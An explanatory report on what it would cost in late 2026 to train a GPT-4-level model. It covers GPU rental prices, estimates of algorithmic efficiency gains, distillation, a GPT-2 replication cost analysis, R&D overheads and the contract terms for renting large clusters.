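The shortage continued after the spring. On 7 September, Ornn put the H100 rental price at $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributed the rise to companies that could not get enough of the newest chips. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

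EconoTimes warns against comparing its two figures directly, and the same caution applies to Ornn's figure. The transaction index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it must have been about $2.62 in the middle of September, nine days after Ornn's $3.28. Either the two indexes measure different parts of the market or the price fell by a fifth in those nine days. Such a fast drop is possible, since Ornn's H100 price had moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within the previous month.

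The 10.8 million GPU-hours cost $30 million at $2.74 an hour and $38 million at the median advertised price. The H100 run was therefore at least a third more expensive in late 2026 than forecast in 2023. It still cost about half of the $63 million quoted for the original run, compared with one third of that figure in the forecast.

At Meta's 41% utilisation, instead of the forecast's 56%, the run would take 14.7 million GPU-hours and cost $40 million at the October transaction price. Training in 8 bits, at the speed NVIDIA's cluster reached with Llama 3.1 405B, would reduce that to 7 million GPU-hours and $19 million. That is below the forecast cost, so better use of the chips can still more than offset the higher rent.

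The rent had hardly changed from the actual market price in 2023. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. If the 24% annual decline had continued, a one-year contract would have cost about $1.30 by the autumn of 2026.

### H100 or B200

Renting newer chips would be a way around the high price of H100s if they did more work per dollar. Ornn's prices for 7 September allow a fair comparison because they come from one index on one date. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.3 times the H100's speed. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory.

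| Chip | Rent per hour, 7 September 2026 | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Rent per hour for 1,000 trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | 989 | $3.32 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 989 | $4.61 |
| B200 | $6.75 | about 2,250 | $3.00 |

The B200 was about 10% cheaper per unit of peak speed, a gap that a small difference in utilisation could erase. The H200 cost 39% more than the H100 but was no faster at arithmetic. Its extra memory is most valuable for running large models, so the premium suggests that inference customers were setting the price.

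Owners gain more from Blackwell than renters do. A GB200, the rack version of the B200, cost its owner about 1.6 times as much as an H100 in 2025, while renting a B200 cost 2.1 times as much as renting an H100 in September 2026. Cloud companies kept much of the saving from the newer chip.

B200 rents then rose further, reaching $8.92 on Ornn's index by early December, according to Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. At that price, H100s are cheaper for training in 16 bits if they rent for less than about $3.90. Two other indexes put the B200 at $8.24 and $6.62 at about the same time, so its price was uncertain by about a third.

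NVIDIA's best benchmark result implies that a GPT-4-scale run takes about 3 million GPU-hours on GB200s. If the slightly slower B200 needed the same number of hours, the run would cost between $20 million and $27 million at these rents. An owner of GB200s would spend less than $6 million on the same hours, at the July 2026 ownership cost of $1.84 an hour. Rents were so high that, by Ornn's calculation, nine months of rent would cover a B200's purchase. Nine months at $8.92 an hour comes to almost $59,000, slightly more than the $54,000 that a GB200 cost with its share of the network.

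### Continued scarcity or a glut

Profits like these normally attract new supply until prices fall, and by late November 2026 there were signs of this. SpaceX, which rents out very large clusters, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered to rent them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price.

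Ornn's indexes had also fallen from their peaks, by 9% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the upgraded B300 (SpaceX资讯, 2026, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups had committed to too many servers.

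Prices had climbed so steeply before those falls that the B200 still rented for a third more than in early September, and the H200 for over 40% more. SpaceX's cut brought prices for small customers down to roughly what Anthropic and Google were paying for bulk orders, so it removed the scarcity premium but left the underlying price high.

New US restrictions on serving Chinese customers also freed up some chips. Сизов reports that the head of one neocloud estimated this might return a gigawatt of computing to the market, which they considered a lot but not enough to cause a glut. Ornn saw only one small dip in on-demand prices after the rule took effect.

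The more serious argument for a glut is about how much AI companies can earn from the chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price per token of AI output fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Usage grew quickly, but spending on AI slowed sharply, especially among the companies that used it most. If these trends continue, companies that rent chips to run models will eventually be unable to pay 2026 rents.

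Falling token prices alone don't show whether chip rents will fall, because each chip also produces more tokens than before. In an interview reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said that the cost of inference at the same quality was falling about 60-fold a year. Patel expects the shortage to last because he thinks each new model makes more tasks worth paying for, and that the number of these tasks grows faster than the supply of chips. 张, in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, reports Patel's claim that Anthropic had a gross margin above 70%, which would let it keep paying high rents for some time. The slowdown in spending counts against Patel's view, since it suggests that companies are finding fewer new uses than his argument requires.

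Memory may limit the supply of GPUs whatever happens to demand. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects the price of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. For a chip with 288 gigabytes, such as the B300, that adds about $4,700, less than a tenth of the per-chip price of a complete system, so the direct effect on rents should be modest. A shortage would matter more, because NVIDIA cannot ship a GPU without memory and customers would have to keep using old chips.

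The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the most extreme forecast. He expects rents of hundreds of dollars an hour once AI systems substantially speed up AI research. Even at $100 an hour, the H100 run would cost more than $1 billion. Aschenbrenner has a large stake in Anthropic and would profit if investors shared his optimism.

Rent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Market participants expected the H100 to keep getting cheaper in 2026, but it didn't. In the spring, SemiAnalysis predicted further increases, which was right for the B200, but it did not foresee the November price cuts. The H100 run would match the 2023 cost forecast only if rents fell to $2, 27% below the October transaction price. Such a fall is plausible, since SpaceX's cuts were about that large.

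Falling prices might not reach customers who need a large cluster. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk said that groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. As a seller, Musk has a reason to talk prices up, but the distinction makes sense because several small groups of chips in different buildings cannot easily replace one large cluster. The forecast's 8,192 H100s exceed the size at which Musk said prices were falling. About 2,300 Blackwell chips could finish the same run in 55 days, which would bring a start-up within that size. At SpaceX's reduced rates, it would still pay $30 million or more.

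## Reaching the same capability with less computation

Newer chips have cut the cost of each operation, though high rental prices have kept much of the saving from start-ups. A start-up that only needs a GPT-4-level model can also save money by using fewer operations in training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests, including one with PhD-level science questions.

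Researchers usually call such gains algorithmic efficiency, although many of them come from better training data.

### Where the savings come from

GPT-4 is reportedly already a mixture of experts. In this design, a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. A developer can therefore add experts without increasing the computation per token.

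A developer can reduce computation further by making the active part of the model smaller. By the six-operations formula, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 13 trillion tokens, the number reportedly used for GPT-4, would take 3.1×10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of GPT-4's total. Later models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee, activate far fewer parameters per token than GPT-4.

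That arithmetic gives the cost of the smaller run, but the resulting model may not be as good as GPT-4. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use an estimate from earlier research that a mixture-of-experts model needs about half the computation of a dense model that performs equally well. GPT-4 presumably had much of that saving already, so most of a sevenfold cut would have to come from other improvements.

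Better data is probably the largest of these. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. An open copy of that collection holds about 9 billion tokens. Newer collections start from scrapes of the whole web and discard most of the pages. Some choose which pages to keep with a classifier, a small model that predicts which ones will improve the model being trained.

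Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much newer training text and newer model recipes reduce the computation needed. (This Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not SemiAnalysis's founder.) They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed for the same score 12-fold, and switching to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

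Large models may gain less from filtering than small ones because they have more capacity, so they can take in a lot of bad text and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model must be trained on the same pages many times, which improves it less than new text would.

The optimiser is the part of the recipe that turns the results of the backward pass into changes to the parameters. The simplest rule moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Adam, long the standard choice, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it.

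In tests on a small model, Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Changes in normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size, also saved less than a factor of two. Most other design changes saved even less.

These savings overlap, so multiplying them together overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues' individual measurements multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Similarly, Patel and Han's 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains multiply to 44, but their rate for both together, 1.57-fold a year, comes to about 15-fold over the six years.

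A developer can also save computation by balancing model size and training data better. With a fixed budget, it can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra budget into model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

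Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that following the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text cuts the computation needed for large models by a factor of two to four. But GPT-4 probably benefited from this already. It was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, or about 46 per active parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. Developers now often train on even more text than the rule recommends because a smaller model is cheaper to run, although this makes training more expensive for a given capability.

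### Learning from a stronger model

Start-ups can now train on the output of models at least as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI could not do to the same extent in 2022. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". At each point in a text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match these probabilities. The student learns more from each example this way than from ordinary text, which shows only the token that actually came next.

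Developers who can't see these probabilities can still train on text generated by the teacher model. They can prompt it for worked solutions, explanations or textbook-style lessons on the skills they want, which the open web may cover badly. Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known example of this approach.

The savings can be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's 2018 language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much computation to train as BERT.

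The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, the model being copied. Training both models took 103% of BERT's computation. A start-up that distils a strong model likewise keeps its costs low only because an earlier developer paid to train that model. Distillation therefore lowers the cost of matching an existing model's capability, but it would not have made the first GPT-4 cheap to build.

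Generating the training text also takes computation. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model of GPT-4's reported size would need about 5.6×10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, almost 3% of GPT-4's training run. That is small for OpenAI, but it would be a large share of the computing budget for a student model trained with only 10^24 FLOP. The start-up pays for this computation when it buys the text or runs an open-weight teacher model on rented chips, and the quoted cost of the final training run may not include it.

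### How quickly the requirement falls

The best-known estimate of the overall rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, about 231 of which had all the necessary data. The results measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

They began with a formula from the Chinchilla work that relates a model's prediction error, or loss L, to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

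L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other terms shrink as the model or its dataset grows, at rates set by α and β. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the year of publication. If a 2022 model predicts text as well as a 2020 model with twice the parameters, its parameters count twice as much. Fitting the formula to the data gives the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data, and adding the two gives the growth rate of effective computation.

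The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted held-out results well. In that version, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, not the later tuning that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

Three years contain 4.5 periods of eight months. If the requirement had halved that often after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, it would have fallen 23-fold by August 2025:

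2×10^25 FLOP ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 9×10^23 FLOP

At October 2026 rents, the $30 million H100 run would then cost about $1.3 million. With a halving time of 14 months, it would take 3.4×10^24 FLOP and cost about $5 million. With a halving time of five months, it would take 1.4×10^23 FLOP and cost about $200,000. So after three years, the interval covers a 25-fold range in cost.

There are also good reasons to doubt the middle of that range. Ho, reviewing the evidence for Epoch AI, concedes that the 2024 method treats all developers at a given date as equally efficient. If developers with the most computing also have better methods, the formula can attribute gains to the wrong cause. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that actual progress could be as much as nine times slower.

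Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the network design behind all the GPT models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. In small models, the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the computation of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

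GPT-4 is already a transformer and apparently had plenty of data for its size, so a later developer can't improve on it by making either of those changes. The apparent speed of progress also depends heavily on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but keeps a constant twofold advantage over dense transformers. For a start-up trying to match GPT-4, the relevant starting point is a 2022 mixture-of-experts model, and most of the 2012–2023 trend came from advances that GPT-4 already had.

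This argument also has weaknesses. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the result for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also left out data selection and everything after pretraining, where much of the progress since GPT-4 has happened. Ho notes that models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains come mainly from scaling up old ideas.

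Ho also notes that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing it with other GPT models implies a two- to fivefold gain in training efficiency each year.

Ho's best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The later stages may matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Such a model can match GPT-4 after a smaller training run, but it needs more computation for every answer.

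Several other estimates range from threefold to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 study led by Ho that estimated about sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Ho's 2024 result alongside a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measured how fast the price of running models fell, and that price can fall without training getting cheaper.

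A more direct method is to pick a capability level and look for later models that reached it with less computation than any before them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its statistical estimate. This method comes close to measuring what a start-up wants to know, but few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores. Ho warns that fitting trends to so few points can produce absurd rates, in one case 30,000-fold a year.

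With this method, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimated algorithmic progress at 16 to 60× per year. A reader objected that the result depended heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, that had been trained with unusually large amounts of computation for their ability, so later developers could match them with much less.

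Something similar may be true of GPT-4, since the first model to reach a capability is rarely the most efficient. But the upper rate of sixtyfold a year can't have lasted long. Over three years, it would reduce the computation needed to match GPT-4 to 9×10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in a few hours.

The table applies some of the other rates to GPT-4 for three years.

| Estimate | Fall in computation per year | FLOP for a GPT-4-capable model after three years |
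|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small training tests | 1.57-fold | 5×10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 2×10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 9×10^23 |
| Study cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 9×10^22 |
| Ho's 2026 guess, all training | 10-fold | 2×10^22 |

In late 2026, estimates of efficiency progress still differed by a factor of ten (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). The last row looks too low for GPT-4, because 2×10^22 FLOP is less than half of what *EngGPT2*'s main training phase took. The slower rates are safer for planning, but even 1.57-fold a year would have cut the cost of the $30 million run to less than $8 million in three years.

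### GPT-2 for $73

One replication is documented well enough to separate the savings due to cheaper chips from those due to better methods. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained a model that beat GPT-2 for about $73. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at $43,000. The run used his open training program, nanochat, and took 3.04 hours on eight H100s at $3 each per hour. Both models took CORE, a set of 22 tests on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

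The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy credits newer chips, faster software, better training text, the Muon optimiser and changes to the model's design.

How much of the 600-fold fall came from cheaper computation, and how much from using less of it, depends on what hardware OpenAI used. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that GPT-2 trained for a week on "32 TPU v3 chips" at $8 an hour each. A TPU is an accelerator that Google designs and rents out. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s per chip in 16-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI used 32 chips, computation at peak speed would have become about 21 times cheaper since 2019, and the new run would have used about 28 times less of it.

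But Google's $8 an hour paid for a device with four chips, according to Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019), which reports that GPT-2 used 256 cores for $256 an hour. Each chip has two cores, so OpenAI must have used 128 chips, or 32 devices. The $43,000 figure is right for 32 devices, but they contained four times as many chips as it implies if each device is counted as one chip. The forum thread *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?* contains the same confusion. One estimate quoted there prices 256 whole devices at $2,048 an hour, and a reply corrects the number of devices to 32.

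In 2019 Wang and Kanwar, in *BFloat16*, gave the speed of a device as up to 420 trillion FLOP/s. That leads to a different split:

| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 devices (128 TPU v3 chips) | 8 H100s | |
| Running time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours | |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590-fold |
| Cost of 10^18 operations at peak speed | $5.29 | $0.84 | 6-fold |
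| Operations available at peak speed | 8.1×10^21 | 8.7×10^19 | 94-fold |
| Useful operations | 1–2×10^21 | 4.3×10^19 | 22- to 44-fold |
| Utilisation | 12–24% | 50% | 2- to 4-fold |

Cheaper peak computation accounts for only a sixfold saving. Google's current specification implies 492 trillion FLOP/s per device, which would reduce the saving to 5.4-fold. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimated that hardware improved about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, but used 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, twice its ordinary 16-bit peak. Using the ordinary peak reduces the gain to 5.5-fold.

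The 94-fold fall in available operations reflects both higher chip utilisation and fewer useful operations. The log in nanochat's *Leaderboard* records 4.33×10^19 useful operations for the new run, half of what the chips could have done at peak speed. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for GPT-2, but its 1.5 billion parameters and about 10.7 billion tokens of text imply roughly 10^21 FLOP for ten passes over the data and twice that for twenty. Gundlach calls 12 passes the most credible number, so the reduction in useful operations is probably nearer 22-fold (ten passes) than 44-fold (twenty).

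The running time is also uncertain. Synced noted in 2019 that OpenAI had not said how long the training took. A different running time would change the $43,000 figure and the utilisation, but not the number of useful operations, which depends only on the model and its data.

A saving of 22- to 44-fold over seven years comes to 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's 1.57-fold, which was also for small models measured against GPT-2's recipe and data. If the computation needed had halved every eight months, the saving over the same seven years would have been more than 1,000-fold. Halving every 14 months, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, would have saved 64-fold.

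Progress was uneven. Karpathy had already replicated GPT-2 for $672 in 2024. Gundlach estimates that this took about a third of the original operations, and attributes the saving to better text and fewer repeated passes over it. Another sevenfold reduction followed within two years. In March 2026 a change of dataset helped cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to nanochat's documentation. RepoPilot, an automatic summary of the project, lists 1.65 hours on 14 March, or about $40 at the same rental price. Some of the speedup came from 8-bit arithmetic rather than from fewer operations.

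### From GPT-2's size to GPT-4's

GPT-4's training took about half a million times as many operations as the $73 run, and several of the savings may not carry over to a run that large. Karpathy found that settings tuned on small models didn't always work on larger ones, and concluded that developers should test changes at the size they intend to train. That is easy when a full run takes three hours, but at GPT-4's size, a full test of one change would cost millions of dollars.

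Gundlach found similar limits in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed level of predictive performance as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The gains looked only slightly smaller in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the winning tricks not to work at larger scales. Contestants have also spent years tuning for one target, so some of their improvements may not help elsewhere.

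The choice of training text raises the same concern. Karpathy's run used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Gundlach suspects that such text may suit particular tests unusually well, so a model could match GPT-2's score without matching its other abilities. A small model also needs only a few billion tokens, which a developer can pick from the best pages on the web. A GPT-4-level model needs trillions, so its developer has to accept lower-quality pages, repeat the good ones or generate more text with another model.

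The $73 run also avoided the engineering problems of a large cluster, because its eight chips were in one machine. Reaching 50% utilisation on one machine is much easier than maintaining it across thousands of chips for two months.

Some improvements could help more at GPT-4's size than in smaller models. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, and the advantage of newer design changes might do the same. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has aimed to keep large runs stable and within the chips' memory. Such work shows almost no benefit in a small test, but a developer might be unable to finish a large run without it.

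## The costs outside the final training run

The price of a final training run excludes experiments, failed runs, staff, data and later tuning. Cheaper chips lower only some of these costs.

### Experiments and failed runs

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They multiplied the chip time of each final run by a factor that covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The factor probably lies between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, so a typical project would use more computing outside the final run than in it.

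There is little evidence for that range. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 took about 14% as much computation as the full model. This is a minimum because it excludes failures and other experiments. In the BLOOM project, smaller models took 63% of the computation, which implies a factor of 2.7. Meta's OPT-175B team estimated that its total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. The upper limit of 4 is a judgement that a developer might need several large trial runs first.

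For GPT-4, the method gives a hardware cost of $90 million over all of development, again counting only the value the chips lost. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the full cost across the four models, which would put GPT-4's total between about $140 million and $190 million. That is consistent with Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million. Energy was only 2% to 6% of the full cost, so cheap electricity would hardly change a start-up's budget.

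If a developer runs the same experiments, cheaper chips reduce the cost of those experiments as much as they reduce the cost of the final run. But the developer may well run more experiments.

### What whole companies spend

Company accounts suggest an even larger gap. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Epoch AI based the total on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. It also had to guess how OpenAI had spread its research costs over several years.

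Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the computation used to train its released models.

| Company and period | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | R&D computing per $1 of final runs |
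|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The shares are rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain.

These ratios are well above Cottier and colleagues' median of 2.2, partly because they measure something broader. A company's R&D bill includes research for later models, models it never releases and text it generates for training. It also includes the cost of chips that sit idle between experiments, which a count of computing operations would leave out. A start-up building one model to a fixed target can avoid some of these costs.

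The independent estimate that GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars also started from company-wide spending. Leaked projections put OpenAI's 2022 spending at $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff, about $505 million in total. A separate calculation of the hardware's purchase price also came to about $500 million. This match is limited support for the estimate, because the first figure is a year's spending by the whole company on all its models and the second is the price of a single cluster.

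The leaked projections can still be used to check the table. If GPT-4's final run cost $63 million, it used about 15% of OpenAI's computing and data budget for 2022, which is within the range of the three companies' shares.

A start-up repeating GPT-4 might need fewer experiments than OpenAI did, because others have already found out what works. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its computing to final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect if this were true, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax still used over three-quarters of its R&D computing for work other than final runs, even though it had unusual help. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Copying evidently doesn't remove the need to experiment, although three companies are too few to show how much it reduces that need.

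### Staff and data

Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, or 19% to 33% if company shares are excluded from staff pay. The researchers had to infer this from lists of contributors. GPT-4's list has 284 names, and the researchers assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model and cost $330,000 a year. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

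Staff costs are a slightly lower share in company accounts. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, about a third of what it spent on R&D computing. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in six months, about two-fifths of what it spent on R&D computing. Lower Chinese salaries may explain some of the difference, but good researchers are expensive there too. Dolphin Research, which writes for investors, puts the cost of MiniMax's R&D staff at about 160,000 yuan a month each, or some $267,000 a year.

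Falling chip prices don't lower the pay of engineers who have managed a large training run. They might even raise it, if more companies can afford a training run and compete for the few engineers with that experience.

Data is the hardest cost to estimate. Cottier and colleagues leave out what developers pay for it, and Dolphin Research notes that company filings contain little information about it. For text from the open web, the main cost is the computing needed to collect and filter it. But Dolphin Research reports that developers rely increasingly on generated text, and it expects them to pay more for private datasets. The R&D computing bill also excludes licences and human labelling. MiniMax outsources its labelling, according to ChinaTalk.

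### Tuning the model and serving users

After pretraining, a developer usually trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing. Chips do this inefficiently because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips must reread its parameters from memory for each token.

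Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Their appendix gives a lower range, 1% to 10%. An operation in reinforcement learning can therefore cost several times as much as one in pretraining.

Suppose a start-up adds reinforcement learning equal to a tenth of GPT-4's computation, at 10% utilisation on H100s:

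2.15×10^24 FLOP ÷ (9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.10 × 3,600 seconds per hour) ≈ 6 million GPU-hours

That is more than half of the 10.8 million GPU-hours in the 2023 forecast for the entire pretraining run. How much reinforcement learning a model needs depends on its purpose. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI allowed for between 1% and 30% of the computation used to train the model they were built on. The original GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, so a start-up that only wanted to repeat it could stay near the bottom of that range, but one that wanted customers in 2026 would probably need more.

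Serving those customers costs money too. MiniMax spent $38 million on it in nine months, against revenue of $53 million. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI considers somewhat speculative. These costs grow with the number of users, so a start-up needn't raise the money before training. But its choice of model affects the cost of serving customers for as long as the model is in use, because each token from a copy of GPT-4 would take about seven times as much arithmetic as one from a model with 40 billion active parameters.

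### Renting thousands of chips for 55 days

So far, these sums treat chip time as something a start-up can buy by the hour. The forecast run needs 8,192 connected H100s for 55 days, and most large neoclouds want customers to sign for at least a year. According to SemiAnalysis, they prefer two or three. At the one-year price in March 2026, the contract would cost:

8,192 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.35 ≈ $169 million

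The run uses 15% of those hours, worth about $25 million, so the start-up would have to commit to spending almost seven times the cost of the run.

Some of the money is due in advance. SemiAnalysis found smaller AI developers agreeing to prepay more than 20% on contracts of four years or longer. A 20% prepayment on even the one-year contract would be $34 million, more than the whole run costs. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the data-centre company IREN collected 45% to 55% of the GPUs' price upfront on recent contracts.

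Cloud companies ask for these terms because they borrow to buy the chips, and lenders look at who has promised to pay the rent. IREN pays about 7% interest on loans for its Microsoft contract and 9% on loans for customers without an investment-grade credit rating. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, gets more than 98% of its revenue from long contracts that customers cannot cancel, and it asks smaller customers for money upfront, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Jefferies Virtual AI Summit summary*. In November 2026 it expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, according to its chief executive, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026).

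A start-up has little bargaining power in such a market. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* describes several customers wanting each GPU that CoreWeave brought online. A cloud company in that position will usually choose a long lease with a financially strong customer over a 55-day lease with a company that might not exist next year.

### Ways round the contract

The simplest alternative is to pay more per hour for a short rental. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt of computing, while IREN's recent three-year contracts brought in a little over $20 million. A short rental may well cost twice as much per hour, although the contracts cover different chips and customers, and the two companies may count megawatts differently.

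Paying double would still make sense for a start-up with only one run to do. At $4.70 an hour, the 55 days would cost $51 million, less than a third of the one-year contract. Amazon sells short, prepaid reservations at $5.97 per H100-hour, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At that price the run would cost $65 million, slightly more than SemiAnalysis's figure for OpenAI's original run. Finding a provider with 8,192 connected chips free for two months is harder than covering the cost.

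A start-up could also stretch the training run to fill the contract. About 1,230 H100s running for a full year supply the same 10.8 million GPU-hours, so the start-up would need a far smaller cluster and pay for no idle time. But it would finish ten months later, and by then cheaper methods would have made its model easier to match.

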